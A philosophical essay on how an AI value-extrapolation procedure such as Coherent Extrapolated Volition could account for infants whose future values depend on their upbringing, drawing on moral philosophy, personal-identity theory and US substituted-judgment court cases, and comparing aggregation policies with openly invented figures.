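R. Jay Wallace reached a similar conclusion in *The View from Here* (2013), a book about regret. In his view, people who wholeheartedly affirm their lives, or someone they love, are committed to affirming whatever made that life or person possible. They can't sincerely wish it had never happened, even if it was wrong. A mother who had a child when she was too young can think her decision was a mistake and still be unable to regret it.

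*The Impossibility of Regret*, in Bioethics Today, quotes Wallace as seeing "no inconsistency whatsoever" in someone looking back and being glad of their own disability while choosing that their children should not have it. The two attitudes can differ because the adult already has a life that includes the disability, while the child is only starting out.

Whether Mortara could regret the police coming to his home and whether the Pope should have sent them are separate questions, though the wager treats them as one. The first depends on how attached he was to being a priest, and the second on the reasons that existed in 1858, when a boy and his parents were living together and wanted to go on doing so. If Wallace is right, we can reject Mortara's verdict without accusing him of insincerity or irrationality, because he may have been unable to regret the event that gave him everything he cared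 about.

### Trying to break the tie

Suppose the extrapolator considers two childhoods for Ana, one devout and one secular, and asks the adult each would produce to judge both.

| Who judges | Devout childhood | Secular childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Ana after a devout childhood | Approves | Rejects |
| Ana after a secular childhood | Rejects | Approves |

Each adult is content with her own childhood and would have hated the other. Since each upbringing produces an adult who approves of it, we can't use that approval to choose between them.

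Harman considers a stricter rule: if someone would reasonably be glad of an action after doing it, and would reasonably regret not doing it, then she should do it. This works for teaching Ana to read, since literate Ana is glad of it and illiterate Ana would probably wish that someone had taught her. But the rule gives no answer for the case in the table, where the two adults disagree. Harman also doubts that the rule is always right. Love can make it reasonable to be glad of a bad choice, so other experiences might make it reasonable to regret a good one.

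The extrapolator shouldn't favor one of Ana's possible childhoods just because the adult it produces approves of it more strongly. In another of Harman's cases, Mary has four children and can barely support them, and she knows that a fifth would make all of them considerably worse off. If she has the fifth, she will love it so much that she can't bear the thought of its not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. She would feel more strongly about the worse choice. Similarly, a childhood could teach Ana to speak of it with passion even if another would have been better for her.

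A more promising repair is to ask each adult for her approval only after she has learned exactly how her upbringing formed her. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people have preferences about how they acquire their preferences, as well as about the results. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence undermines autonomy because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. Suppose devout Ana discovers that her parents hid letters from an aunt who had left the church, and told her that the aunt was dead. She might withdraw her approval. If secular Ana finds nothing like this in her own past, the tie breaks in favour of the secular childhood, but it would break the other way if only the secular parents had deceived her.

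This repair helps catch upbringings that depend on lies, but it does little when both sets of parents were honest, since people often keep beliefs they know they owe to where they grew up. They also learn from their upbringing which influences to object to. Mortara told listeners in Venice that as a child he had been ignorant of his baptism and of the grace working in him. A critic would call that a hidden influence, but Mortara thought it was the best thing that had ever happened to him.

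The extrapolator could instead ask people who were raised differently, since their approval would not be a product of the childhood they are judging. This works well for a sect that beats its children. The sect's adult members may say the beatings did them good, but nearly everyone else is appalled. The result for devout and secular childhoods depends on what the extrapolator requires. If outsiders have to prefer the childhood to their own, both fail, because secular Ana rejects the devout one and devout Ana rejects the secular one. If outsiders only have to find it tolerable, both probably pass. A majority vote would break the tie, but the answer would then depend on which group is larger. Many Catholics in the Papal States, for example, would have voted against a Jewish childhood for a baptised boy.

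The outsiders' judgement does help with the Mortara case in another way. Protestants, Jews and some Catholics who disagreed about which religion was true could all agree that police shouldn't take a child from loving parents over a servant's secret baptism. They were judging the method, and people from different upbringings can agree more easily about methods than about the beliefs those methods produce.

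The last fix is to consult only people who have lived both ways. Mill proposed this test for pleasures in *Utilitarianism*. He thought that if nearly everyone who knows two pleasures well prefers one, that one is better. For upbringings, the obvious judges are people who have left or joined a religion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people with devout childhoods leave, 5% of people with secular childhoods convert, and everyone who switches prefers the life they switched to.

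| People raised in each way | Leave the religion | Join it | Movers who prefer the secular life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 devout, 1,000 secular | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 1,000 devout, 10,000 secular | 300 | 500 | 38% |

The conclusion reverses when the secular population grows, although nobody's experience has changed. Comparing the rates of leaving corrects for population size, and 30% against 5% seems to favor the secular childhood. But those who left are mostly the people whom the religion suited least, and the 700 who stayed have never lived as unbelievers. A strict community might also lose few members because it shuns those who leave.

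Nobody fully experiences two childhoods. A convert at 25 knows adult devotion but not what it is like to learn prayers from a grandmother, and it is still difficult to hold two whole lives in one mind. People also become attached to what they have experienced, which can bias their advice. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses this problem for women who ask mothers whether to have children. The mothers know what it is like, but they may recommend it because they are glad that their own children exist. Converts might recommend their new faith for a similar reason.

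Mortara would qualify as a judge under this repair. He had lived as a Jew for six years and as a Catholic for decades, and he said he had studied both religions. An extrapolator that relied on people who had lived both ways would have to count his judgment in favour of the Pope.

### Clayton's legitimacy without approval

The political philosopher Matthew Clayton offers a way to judge an upbringing that doesn't depend on whether the child later approves of it. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006) he compares parents with governments. Nobody chooses the state they are born into, the state coerces them, and its decisions deeply affect their lives. Many liberals, following Rawls, conclude that governments should justify what they do with reasons that citizens of different religions could all accept. Clayton points out that children don't choose their parents either, and that parents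 also coerce them and affect their lives at least as deeply. So he thinks parents should follow the same rule.

On Clayton's account, parents may teach a child to read, to treat others fairly and to look after her health, because people with different convictions can accept the reasons for doing so. They may not set out to make her a Catholic or an atheist. Clayton objects to infant baptism because it enrolls children in a religion before they can decide for themselves. Even if the child grows up to be happy with her baptism, that doesn't make it legitimate, because her parents needed a justification when they acted.

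On his account, the kidnapping of Edgardo Mortara was wrong whatever Mortara later thought of it, because the Church took him by force for a reason that only people who shared its doctrine could accept. Applied consistently, though, the account also implies that Edgardo's parents wronged him by raising him as a Jew, which most people who condemn the kidnapping don't believe. Supporters can reply that the kidnapping was a much greater wrong, and that a parent's mistake about religious teaching wouldn't justify anyone in removing the child. Even so, many religious parents would say that teaching their children to pray is part of loving them.

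Clayton's rule is of limited help to an extrapolator, because his argument depends on parents having real power over a real child, and an imagined childhood coerces nobody. The extrapolator could still adopt the rule and assume that Ana's parents teach her only what people of different faiths could accept. She would then probably grow up with fewer religious attachments than most children of devout parents and approve of having been left to decide. Devout Ana would object that such an upbringing withholds the most important thing her parents know.

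## Does the extrapolator find the infant's will or write a new person?

Whichever childhood the extrapolator assumes for Ana, it ends up with an imagined adult whose views it treats as Ana's. Someone who objects that this adult is a stranger could mean that she isn't the same individual as the infant, that she is the same individual but her values aren't the infant's, or that the extrapolator is the author of those values because it picked the childhood. These objections are easy to confuse, but one can apply to an extrapolator when another doesn't.

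### Is the adult the same individual?

Eric Olson, a philosopher who holds that people are animals, would say that Ana is the same individual whether she grows up devout or secular. In *The Human Animal* (1997) he argues that a human being continues to exist as long as its basic life functions do, such as breathing, circulation and metabolism. The infant and the woman of thirty are one organism, whatever she is taught. On this view Jack Yufe would have been the same individual if his mother had taken him to Germany.

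Derek Parfit gave psychology the main role in personal identity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He started with direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or trait. Two days in a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many of these connections as hold from one day to the next in the lives of nearly all actual people. Overlapping chains of strong connections make someone psychologically continuous over time, so an old man can be the same person as the boy whose days he has forgotten.

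An infant fits this account awkwardly. Its habits and recognition of faces carry over from day to day, but it has no plans for tomorrow and few beliefs. If that is too little for strong connection, the chain begins later, perhaps at age two or three, and the adult was never the infant. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the account, since Ana's mother will be sure that the baby photographs show Ana.

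Parfit thought identity mattered less than people suppose. He imagined surgeons putting each half of a man's brain into a new body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. The man can't be both of them, and neither has a better claim to be him, but Parfit denied that this is as bad as dying. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, and that connection comes in degrees. A woman of thirty has very little connection to the six-month-old she grew from. She remembers nothing from that age and has kept at most some of the infant's temperament.

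The woman Ana will really become, however, will be just as distant from the infant as the imagined adult is, and we don't say that growing up replaces a child with a stranger. If that distance disqualified the imagined adult from speaking for the infant, it would also disqualify every real adult from speaking about their own infancy.

### McMahan's discount

Weak ties between infant and adult might still affect how much the infant has at stake. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan holds that the infant and the adult are the same individual, because enough of the same brain can still produce consciousness. But he thinks the strength of a being's interest in its future depends on how closely its present mind is tied to the mind it will have then. He calls this a time-relative interest. The ties are closer when more of the mental life carries over, when it is richer, and when earlier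 and later states refer to each other, as when someone hopes for something and later remembers hoping for it.

McMahan illustrates this with a twenty-year-old who has a disease that will kill her painlessly within five years. A treatment would cure her but erase her memories and change her personality. People who have had it usually live long, happy lives, with values very different from their old ones. McMahan expects most people to have doubts about accepting the treatment, even though the cured patient would be the same individual and have many more good years.

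In simplified form, the idea is

present interest = good in the future × strength of the ties

where the strength runs from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good adult life contains 100 units of good. Someone of twenty whose ties to that life average 0.8 has an interest of 80 in it, while an infant whose ties average 0.05 has an interest of 5. This is how McMahan explains the common belief that dying at twenty is worse for the person who dies than dying at six months, even though the infant loses more years.

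Suppose a devout life would contain 100 units of good for Ana and a secular one 80. Her present interest in the better life is only 20 × 0.05, or 1. Her interest in being picked up when she cries tonight keeps nearly its full weight, because her mind will have barely changed by then. An extrapolator who consulted only the infant's present interests would therefore learn a lot about the infant's need for comfort but almost nothing about religion.

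But present interests can't be all that matters, because then harming an infant in a way that took effect only decades later would hardly matter. McMahan, writing about injuries before birth, answers that the injury also frustrates the interests of the later person, who by then has them at full strength. So the grown Ana's interests do count. An adult with two working legs would want to keep them, whatever her childhood. But devout Ana will have a strong interest in her church staying open and secular Ana may have none, so counting later interests on such matters again requires choosing an upbringing.

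### What a man who had never been competent would choose

Even if the adult is the same individual as the infant, her values may not be the infant's. American judges faced a similar problem with patients who had never been able to make medical decisions and had left no wishes to follow.

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in state institutions in Massachusetts since 1923. He had a profound intellectual disability, with a mental age of about two years and eight months, and communicated by gestures and grunts. In April 1976 doctors diagnosed acute leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30% to 40% chance of remission, probably lasting two to thirteen months, but would make him very ill first. Without it he would die within weeks or months, probably without pain. Most patients who can choose accept the treatment, but his two doctors advised against it. A probate judge ordered that he not receive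 it, and he died that September.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had approved the order in July, and it gave its reasons in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977). It held that people who can't make medical decisions have the same right to refuse treatment as those who can. A judge should exercise the right for them through substituted judgment, which means working out what the patient would choose. The doctrine dates back to 1816, when an English court used it to make a gift from the estate of a man who could no longer manage his affairs.

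The judges asked what Saikewicz would decide if he were competent but also took into account that he wasn't and never would be. This makes sense as advice, though it sounds contradictory. Someone who understood medicine, and knew they were about to wake up as Saikewicz, would ask what chemotherapy is like for a man who can't understand why strangers are restraining him and making him sick. The guardian appointed for the case pointed out that other patients know why they are in pain and have hope to make it bearable. The court gave little weight to what most patients choose, because most patients would understand what was happening to them.

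The judges imagined Saikewicz with some added knowledge and otherwise as he was. They could instead have asked what he would say about chemotherapy if he had been born without his disability, learned a trade and joined a church. They based their decision on pain, fear and confusion, all of which he could experience. An extrapolator could reason in the same way about an infant who might need an operation. It couldn't do so about whether grown children owe their parents obedience, because nothing in the infant bears on the answer.

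### Snow in summer

New York's highest court refused to ask what such a patient would choose when it decided two cases together in *Eichner v. Dillon* (1981). One concerned Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order. He had suffered severe brain damage during a hernia operation, and a respirator was keeping him alive. Years earlier he had told his community that he wouldn't want "extraordinary business" of this kind, and he repeated it a couple of months before he went into hospital. The court found clear and convincing evidence that he had made the decision himself, and upheld the request to remove the respirator.

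John Storar was 52 and had a mental age of about 18 months. He was dying of bladder cancer and needed blood transfusions every 8 to 15 days. His mother, who was 77 and visited him almost daily, asked the doctors to stop them. She testified that she couldn't tell whether he wanted to live, but she believed he would want the transfusions to end because he disliked them and tried to avoid them. The lower courts agreed with her. *In re Storar*, the appeal ruling before the case reached the highest court, relied partly on *Saikewicz*.

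Storar's behaviour could suggest either that he wanted the transfusions or that he didn't. Staff had to sedate him before each one, but afterwards he had more energy, took walks, ran, and stole cigarette butts and tried to eat them. His mother took his reluctance as a sign of what he wanted, but someone who had watched him run might have concluded that he wanted the treatment.

An expert at the hearing said that asking what Storar would want if he were competent was like asking, "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The judges quoted the remark and agreed that the inquiry was unrealistic. They treated Storar, an adult, as an infant. Under New York law a parent may consent to an infant's treatment but may not deprive the infant of lifesaving care, so the judges reversed the ruling that had favoured his mother, although Storar had already died.

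The question seems meaningful, though the remark about snow implies that it isn't. A better comparison is the philosopher W. V. Quine's question of whether Bizet and Verdi would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots. That question makes sense, but no fact about the two composers settles it. Similarly, "if Storar had been competent" doesn't specify whether he would have been a farmer or a priest. On David Lewis's theory of such statements, roughly, "he would have refused" is true only if, among the situations in which he is competent, he refuses in all those most like the real one. All the competent Storars would probably have wanted less pain, but they might have disagreed about how much pain a few more months of life were worth.

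An infant's case is less strange than Storar's, because there was never going to be a fact about what Storar would want as a competent adult. It is ordinary to imagine Ana at thirty, since she will probably reach that age and there will then be a fact about what she wants. But that fact will depend on the upbringing she really gets, and she has no opinion about obedience yet.

### The judgment about Beth

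The closest case to extrapolating an infant's volition is *Care & Protection of Beth* (1992). Beth was born in September 1986 to two minors, and the state took legal custody of her within weeks. When she was a few months old, the straps of her car seat cut off her oxygen in a road accident and left her in an irreversible coma, dependent on a breathing machine and a feeding tube. A judge had to decide whether doctors should use extraordinary measures to resuscitate her if her heart or breathing stopped. Massachusetts law required him to use five factors to work out what she would choose if she were competent.

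| Factor | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| Preferences she had expressed | None |
| Her religious convictions | No information |
| Effect on her family | Little, since the family had never been intact |
| Side effects of treatment | Substantial invasion of her body |
| Prognosis | Hopeless with or without resuscitation |

The judge concluded that Beth would refuse, and the Supreme Judicial Court affirmed his decision when she was five. Only the last two factors gave him much evidence, and they would have been the same for any child in that coma. He said that he had no information about Beth's moral or religious values because her family hadn't been involved. This suggests that if she had come from a close Jewish or Catholic family, he might have treated its faith as evidence of hers. That would have meant assuming an upbringing for a child who had been conscious for only a few months.

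Justice Nolan dissented. He accepted that nobody has to take extraordinary measures to prolong their own life or the life of someone they act for, but he objected that the judge had no evidence of what Beth would choose. He called the court's reasoning "a cruel charade". He had also dissented in *Guardianship of Doe* (1992), in which the court considered whether a woman with a profound intellectual disability, then in a vegetative state, would choose to end her tube feeding.

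The Saikewicz court used substituted judgment to stop people from assuming that a disabled patient must always accept treatment that many competent patients would refuse. But in a footnote to Beth's case, the judges said that for children the criteria and reasoning are in practice the same as those for deciding the child's best interests. *Medical Treatment Decisions for Children in DCF Custody*, a Massachusetts legal guide, traces that view to a 1978 case about a child with leukaemia whose parents refused chemotherapy. If so, saying that Beth "would refuse" resuscitation means only that it would be bad for her, but makes the decision sound like hers.

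Massachusetts law still uses this wording. As of July 2026, *Section 5-306A* lets a court authorise certain treatments for a minor or an incapacitated person only if it finds that the person, "if not incapacitated, would consent".

An extrapolator risks attributing its own choice of values to an infant such as Ana. It could defensibly say that a certain upbringing would be good for her, but it would then have to defend its view of what is good. If it says instead that Ana would want what that upbringing teaches, it makes the same choice but presents it as hers.

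### Feinberg's two paradoxes

If the imagined adult's values aren't yet the infant's, they may belong to whoever chose the childhood. Parents face a version of this problem, and Joel Feinberg set out two paradoxes about it in his essay defending the child's right to an open future.

The paradox of self-fulfilment begins with the thought that parents should help a child fulfil itself. But an infant has few settled interests, and its parents help create the ones it will have. They can't decide which interests to create by asking what would fulfil the child, because that depends partly on which interests they create. For example, a fulfilling life for Ana will probably include music if her parents teach her music, and boats if they take her sailing.

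The paradox of self-determination concerns the adult, whose life should be the product of her own choices, but those choices come from the self she already has. If she determined that self, she did so as an earlier self, which a still earlier self must have determined, and so on back to an infant who determined nothing.

Feinberg replied that a self develops gradually. A child has inclinations from the start, and its parents respond to them. An infant who hates noise gets a quieter house, and a toddler who takes apart every toy gets more things to take apart. At each stage, outside influences and the existing self together produce a slightly more developed self. The child contributes almost nothing to this process at first, then more and more, until the adult can fairly call the result her own. Parents can also partly escape the first paradox by noticing what a child already enjoys and building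 on it.

As a sceptic can point out, every contribution the child makes comes from a self formed by genes and circumstances it didn't choose. The same is true of every adult, yet we still distinguish a woman who decided to become a nurse from one whose father forced her into it. Feinberg only needs enough self-determination to support that distinction, and gradually taking part in shaping oneself seems enough.

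### Has an infant a will to find?

Tamar Schapiro's *What Is a Child?* (1999) gives a different account of why a young child's choices aren't fully its own. It draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that an action is truly someone's own when it comes from principles she has adopted, rather than from whichever impulse is strongest. Adults have settled, well or badly, on some way of governing their impulses, but young children haven't. Schapiro compares them to a society that doesn't yet have a constitution, with many wants but no established way of deciding what the whole society wants.

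She thinks children work their way out of this predicament largely through play. A girl who plays a doctor in the morning and a pirate in the afternoon is trying out acting as a particular sort of person before she is one. Adults may overrule a child in ways that would insult another adult, but they also have to help her reach the point where nobody needs to.

If Schapiro is right, an infant has wants, such as food and comfort, but no hidden will for an extrapolator to uncover.

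In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), Agnes Callard asks how anyone can be responsible for acquiring a new value. She adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values a person already has, they are only working out who they already were. If it doesn't, acquiring it happened to them and was not something they did. Either way, they have not made themselves into someone new.

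Callard argues that a woman can't gain a new value by approving of it, because she can only judge it by the values she already holds. Concluding that she ought to care about politics isn't the same as caring about it. Training herself in something whose worth she already sees doesn't give her a new value either. Someone who joins a gym for her health may come to enjoy exercise, but she valued health from the start.

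Callard's solution is that the later self has authority over the earlier one. Someone learning to love opera takes her standard from the opera lover she is trying to become, whom she understands poorly at first and better as she goes on. Her present desires, not her future self, drive the change, but their success depends on how well they fit the person she is aiming to be. Parents, teachers and lovers can help, but they typically can't bring about such a change in someone who doesn't take part in it.

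On Callard's account, an adult who doesn't yet exist can guide her younger self because the younger self is trying to become her. A girl of eight who gets up early to practise the piano may be aspiring in this sense, and perhaps a toddler who copies her brother's prayers has begun to. A six-month-old isn't trying to become either devout Ana or secular Ana. If the extrapolator selects one of them to speak for the infant, Callard's account doesn't explain why the infant should look up to her.

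### A share in an imagined childhood

The extrapolator could reply that the child does help shape who she becomes, because she makes choices in the childhood it imagines. In the model, Ana throws her violin across the room at five, and her parents give up and buy her a drum. People still make their own choices when someone predicts them, as a wife does when her husband knows she will order the fish. So if the model is accurate, the forecast includes Ana's contribution.

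A husband may predict what his wife will order, but she still gets to order, and she can surprise him by asking for the lamb. An extrapolator that acts on its prediction is like a husband who orders for her before she sits down. The real Ana hasn't thrown anything, and she has supplied only the starting state of the model.

The infant's contribution shrinks further if the model is coarse. An extrapolator that can't follow one child through eighteen years has to use averages, such as what children with this temperament, language and family usually come to think. An average leaves out the thrown violin, and the forecast applies equally to every child like Ana. We can roughly measure the infant's contribution by replacing her with another infant and seeing how much the answer changes. In the invented table for Ana and Ben, changing the infant changed the answer much less than changing the upbringing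 did.

Yudkowsky seems to care about something like this share. He wants CEV to extrapolate his process of moral thinking, which he describes as chipping away at a question while he waits for a good idea. He also guesses that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies instead of getting one from their extrapolated volitions. With an infant, the extrapolator also has to imagine how this process begins, including which questions first strike her as worth thinking about.

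### Are parents authors in the same sense?

Influencing who an infant becomes is not enough to make the extrapolator the author of that adult. Parents choose their children's upbringing too, and nobody thinks that every child is merely a character its parents invented. Yudkowsky grants that the programmers of an AI may have an enormous effect on humanity's future, but adds that a bird chirping outside their window may as well. The bird isn't an author, because an author chooses something for its result and the bird has no idea what it is changing.

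Parents sometimes decide in advance what kind of person their child will become. László Polgár, a Hungarian educator, decided before he had children that he would raise prodigies, and he taught his three daughters at home, with chess at the centre. Susan and Judit became grandmasters and Sofia an international master. But the result wasn't his alone. By the family's account, the parents had been thinking of mathematics when Susan, as a small child, found a chess set and became fascinated with it. Polgár couldn't have foreseen her interest, and he had to adapt his plan to it.

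An extrapolator powerful enough to do the modelling would be much closer to an author than Polgár was, because it could see where each childhood led before choosing one. Yudkowsky would allow designers about three attempts at defining the procedure, which he calculates as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since three options amount to about 1.6 yes-or-no choices. Choosing among three childhoods for Ana would give an extrapolator the same 1.6 bits. Deciding whether grown children owe their parents obedience takes only one bit, so the choice of childhood would be enough to settle the question if the three led to different answers.

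An extrapolator that didn't look ahead would have less of this control. It might apply a rule fixed in advance, such as "assume the family she has", without checking the result. It would resemble an ordinary parent, who influences a child greatly without choosing which adult the child becomes. The rule's designers might still have foreseen roughly what it would favour.

Jürgen Habermas drew a related distinction in *The Future of Human Nature* when he objected to parents choosing their children's genes to produce particular traits. He argued that people who resent their upbringing can later challenge it, reinterpret it and partly free themselves from it, but can't do this with an intention their parents wrote into their genes. Such parents therefore become co-authors of the child's life. Imagined upbringings fall somewhere in between. The real Ana can grow up and protest that she never held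 the view attributed to her, but if the AI acts while she is an infant, her protest will come decades after the decision.

### When the imagined child might be a person

So far the imagined Ana has been only a forecast. Readers of the 2004 essay often asked what would happen if modeling people accurately required simulating them in such detail that the simulation became a person. In that case, the extrapolator would literally have created a new person.

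Yudkowsky replied that he can imagine other people, at least approximately, without creating new people in his head, and that the procedure needs only the abstract features of what people would want, not a perfect copy of anyone. He conceded that forbidding sentient simulations might make predictions about individuals less accurate, but thought predictions about humanity as a whole might still be good enough. He also worried that the ban might introduce systematic biases, or prevent the procedure from predicting what people would decide on some moral questions, including which simulations are sentient. "Ask me again about this problem in a year," he wrote. In a 2008 blog post he proposed looking for a test that could identify some computations as definitely not people. The test could wrongly reject harmless computations, as long as it never passed a person. Nick Bostrom later used the term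 "mind crime" for the mistreatment of simulated minds inside an AI.

Some philosophers doubt that simulating a person would create one. John Searle argued that a simulated mind needn't be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Others reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that minds may be more like calculations than like rain. Nobody has settled this, so a cautious designer would have to allow that a detailed simulation might be a person.

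The problem is harder with infants than with adults, because much of an adult's upbringing has already shaped the adult's brain, and the extrapolator can examine those effects without simulating the childhood. To find out what an infant like Ana would come to value, it may have to simulate the experiences that form her values, including illnesses, lonely nights and the death of a grandmother. Simulating three upbringings for each of a million infants to the age of eighteen would mean 54 million years of simulated childhood. To estimate the spread of outcomes accurately, the extrapolator might also have to include upbringings that no decent person would give a child.

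If those simulated children were people, they wouldn't be the infants they were modelled on. On Olson's view, this is because they wouldn't be the same organisms. On a psychological account, a simulated Ana and the real one would both continue from the same infant mind, like the two men with half a brain each. The simulated Ana's opinion on obedience would then be her own, formed through a childhood she had really lived. It would be evidence about what the infant might come to think, as an identical twin's opinion would be. The extrapolator would also have a duty to her, at least not to delete her once she had answered.

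The simplest way to avoid creating people is to keep the model coarse, using averages instead of the details of a particular child's days. But Ana herself influences the forecast through those details, such as when she throws the violin and her parents buy her a drum instead.

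## What could a procedure do with infants?

Any procedure that covers everyone alive has to treat infants in some way from the day it starts, however detailed its model of them is. It could leave infants out and rely on the adults who care for them. It could use the upbringing each infant is most likely to get, average over many upbringings, or act only on what nearly all upbringings would lead the child to want. It could also protect the infant's present interests and wait for the real child to grow up. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky raised the possibility of requiring infants to grow into a mature state before they decide anything for themselves.

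We can compare these policies using Ana's row in the invented table. Her chance of agreeing that grown children owe their parents obedience was 0.8 under upbringing 1, 0.3 under upbringing 2 and 0.2 under upbringing 3. Suppose she also has an eye infection that could blind her, and that under each upbringing there is a 0.99 chance that her adult self would want doctors to have treated it.

| Policy | Do grown children owe their parents obedience? | Should doctors treat the infection? |
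|---|---|---|
| Leave infants out | Whatever the adults want | Whatever the adults want |
| Use the most likely upbringing (here, upbringing 1) | 0.80, yes | 0.99, yes |
| Average, with equal weights | 0.43, no | 0.99, yes |
| Average, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.59, yes | 0.99, yes |
| Act only on what nearly all upbringings share | 0.20 to 0.80, so no action | 0.99, yes |
| Protect present interests and wait | No answer until Ana has grown up | Yes, because the infection hurts her now |
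| Require growth first | No answer until Ana is mature | 0.99, yes, but perhaps too late for her eyes |

All the policies that count Ana produce the same result for the infection. Their results for obedience differ, and the averaging policy's result also changes with the weights.

### Leaving it to the adults

If the procedure leaves infants out, it extrapolates only the adults and does whatever they want for Ana. Arbital defends this treatment for animals, and its argument is even stronger for infants. Strong wishes count for more in CEV, so a small group that cares about animals could protect them, and few people would gain much from hurting them. Far more people feel strongly about infants, so the adults would almost certainly have Ana's infection treated.

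Parents are worse placed to answer the question about obedience, because obedience is owed to them. They are also somebody's children, which ought to make them fairer, but many have children still at home and no living parents to obey. Idealisation might remove some of this bias, but the policy depends on its removing most of it.

Relying on adults also burdens some adults more than others. Arbital describes a scheme of Nick Bostrom's in which each party has a limited amount of influence and uses more of it on the decisions it cares about most. Arbital suggests it is fair that people who love animals would have to use some of their influence to protect them. If the same applied to infants, a couple with a newborn would use influence on the baby that their childless neighbours could keep for other things.

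People who want a wider extrapolation base ask us to imagine a procedure that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. The men or the executive might turn out to care about everyone after enough reflection, but nobody left out would want to depend on that. The comparison only partly fits infants, because the men may get an excluded woman's views wrong, while Ana has no view about obedience to get wrong. But Ana will probably live with the result for longer than any of the people who chose it.

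### One likely childhood, or an average of many

The procedure could use only the most likely upbringing. If upbringing 1 has a 60% chance, it outputs 0.8 and ignores the 40% chance that Ana grows up some other way. The result also depends on whatever is wrong with the place where she was born. If most girls there leave school at eleven, the procedure assumes that Ana will too, and treats the modest hopes of the woman she would become as what the infant wants. Idealisation could give that woman the facts she missed at school, but it's less clear that it could give her the ambitions she might have developed there.

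Averaging keeps all three childhoods. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ that add up to 1, the result is

chance of yes = 0.8*w*₁ + 0.3*w*₂ + 0.2*w*₃

Suppose upbringings 2 and 3 split whatever weight upbringing 1 doesn't get. Their average is 0.25, so the answer changes from no to yes when

0.8*w*₁ + 0.25(1 − *w*₁) > 0.5, that is, when *w*₁ > 0.45

So whoever sets the weight of upbringing 1 can decide the answer by choosing a third or a half, both of which look reasonable.

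Equal weights are less neutral than they seem, because the result depends on how the extrapolator divides up childhoods. Suppose upbringing 1 is devout, and the extrapolator counts a devout Catholic childhood and a devout Muslim one separately, each with a chance of 0.8. The equal-weight average rises from 0.43 to 0.53, and the answer becomes yes, although nobody has learned anything about Ana.

Averaging over the three possible Anas makes more sense as a response to uncertainty about which one will exist than as a compromise between them. The weights should then be the chances of each upbringing, which depend on what the AI does. Arbital illustrates compromise with two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You should look for a kind they both like, and if there isn't one, bring something that one likes and the other can put up with, perhaps tossing a coin over who gets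 the better deal. That is a good way to treat two people who both exist, but at most one of the Anas ever will, and we don't owe the other two a fair share.

### What nearly every childhood shares

The extrapolator could instead find the lowest chance of a yes across all the upbringings it allows, and act only if that chance is high enough. The infection passes, with a lowest chance of 0.99. For Ana, accepting obedience and rejecting it both fail, each with a lowest chance of 0.2.

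This policy needs the floor that excludes the worst childhoods, since the bad institution alone would prevent agreement on close, lasting relationships. It also needs a threshold, which the designers have to choose. With the institution excluded, Ana's lowest chance of wanting such relationships is 0.93, which passes a threshold of 0.9 but fails one of 0.95. The choice of threshold affects far fewer questions than the choice of weights does.

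This is probably the closest of the six policies to the spirit of CEV. Arbital gives the example of people who agree that they don't want a runaway AI to eat them but want many different pizza toppings. A friendly AI should stop them from being eaten and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid", but not to do humanity's work for them or decide their futures. He also expected wishes to converge more often where the need was more obvious.

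A weakness is that every available childhood might share the same mistake. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to go far enough to discover which ordinary modern practices would later horrify people as slavery horrifies us, and his list of candidates includes sending children to school. He may not have meant that example seriously, but if all the childhoods on the extrapolator's list involve school, the resulting adults may all approve of it for the reasons Mortara approved of his own education. The extrapolator could invent childhoods that nobody has today, but it would know much less about how they would turn out.

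### Why a "no" should need less agreement

Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He required more agreement the narrower the future the AI would steer people into, and less agreement the narrower the future it would merely rule out. He also proposed that spread (the unpredictability or splitting of an extrapolated volition), muddle and distance should weaken a wish for action faster than they weakened an objection.

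He gave no formula, but a made-up one shows the effect on Ana. Her spread is the gap between her highest and lowest chances, which is 0.6 for obedience. The formula multiplies her objections by (1 − spread), which is 0.4, and her support by (1 − spread)², which is 0.16. One possible law makes grown children obey their parents, and another forbids parents to ask for obedience. If Ana objects to whichever law conflicts with her view, and the three upbringings have equal weight, her vote works out as follows.

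| Law | Ana's support | Ana's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Grown children must obey | 0.43 × 0.16 = 0.07 | 0.57 × 0.4 = 0.23 |
| Parents may not ask for obedience | 0.57 × 0.16 = 0.09 | 0.43 × 0.4 = 0.17 |

She counts mostly against both laws. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, she still counts more against each law than for it, so the choice of weights no longer decides whether she counts more for or against them. Her wish for doctors to treat the infection has no spread and keeps its full strength.

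Under a related rule, Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to leave the options open and wait where humanity's course depends on decisions it has yet to make. This fits Ana reasonably well, because the AI would pass neither law and she could make up her own mind later. But waiting lets an undecided adult make the open decision herself, while much of Ana's spread comes from decisions that her parents, her teachers and the AI will make about her childhood.

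An objection also can't count as a veto just because some possible childhood would produce it. If it did, and one childhood in a hundred would make Ana object to vaccines, nobody would be allowed to vaccinate her. The extrapolator therefore has to decide how likely a childhood must be before the resulting adult can veto something, which brings back a milder version of the problem of choosing weights.

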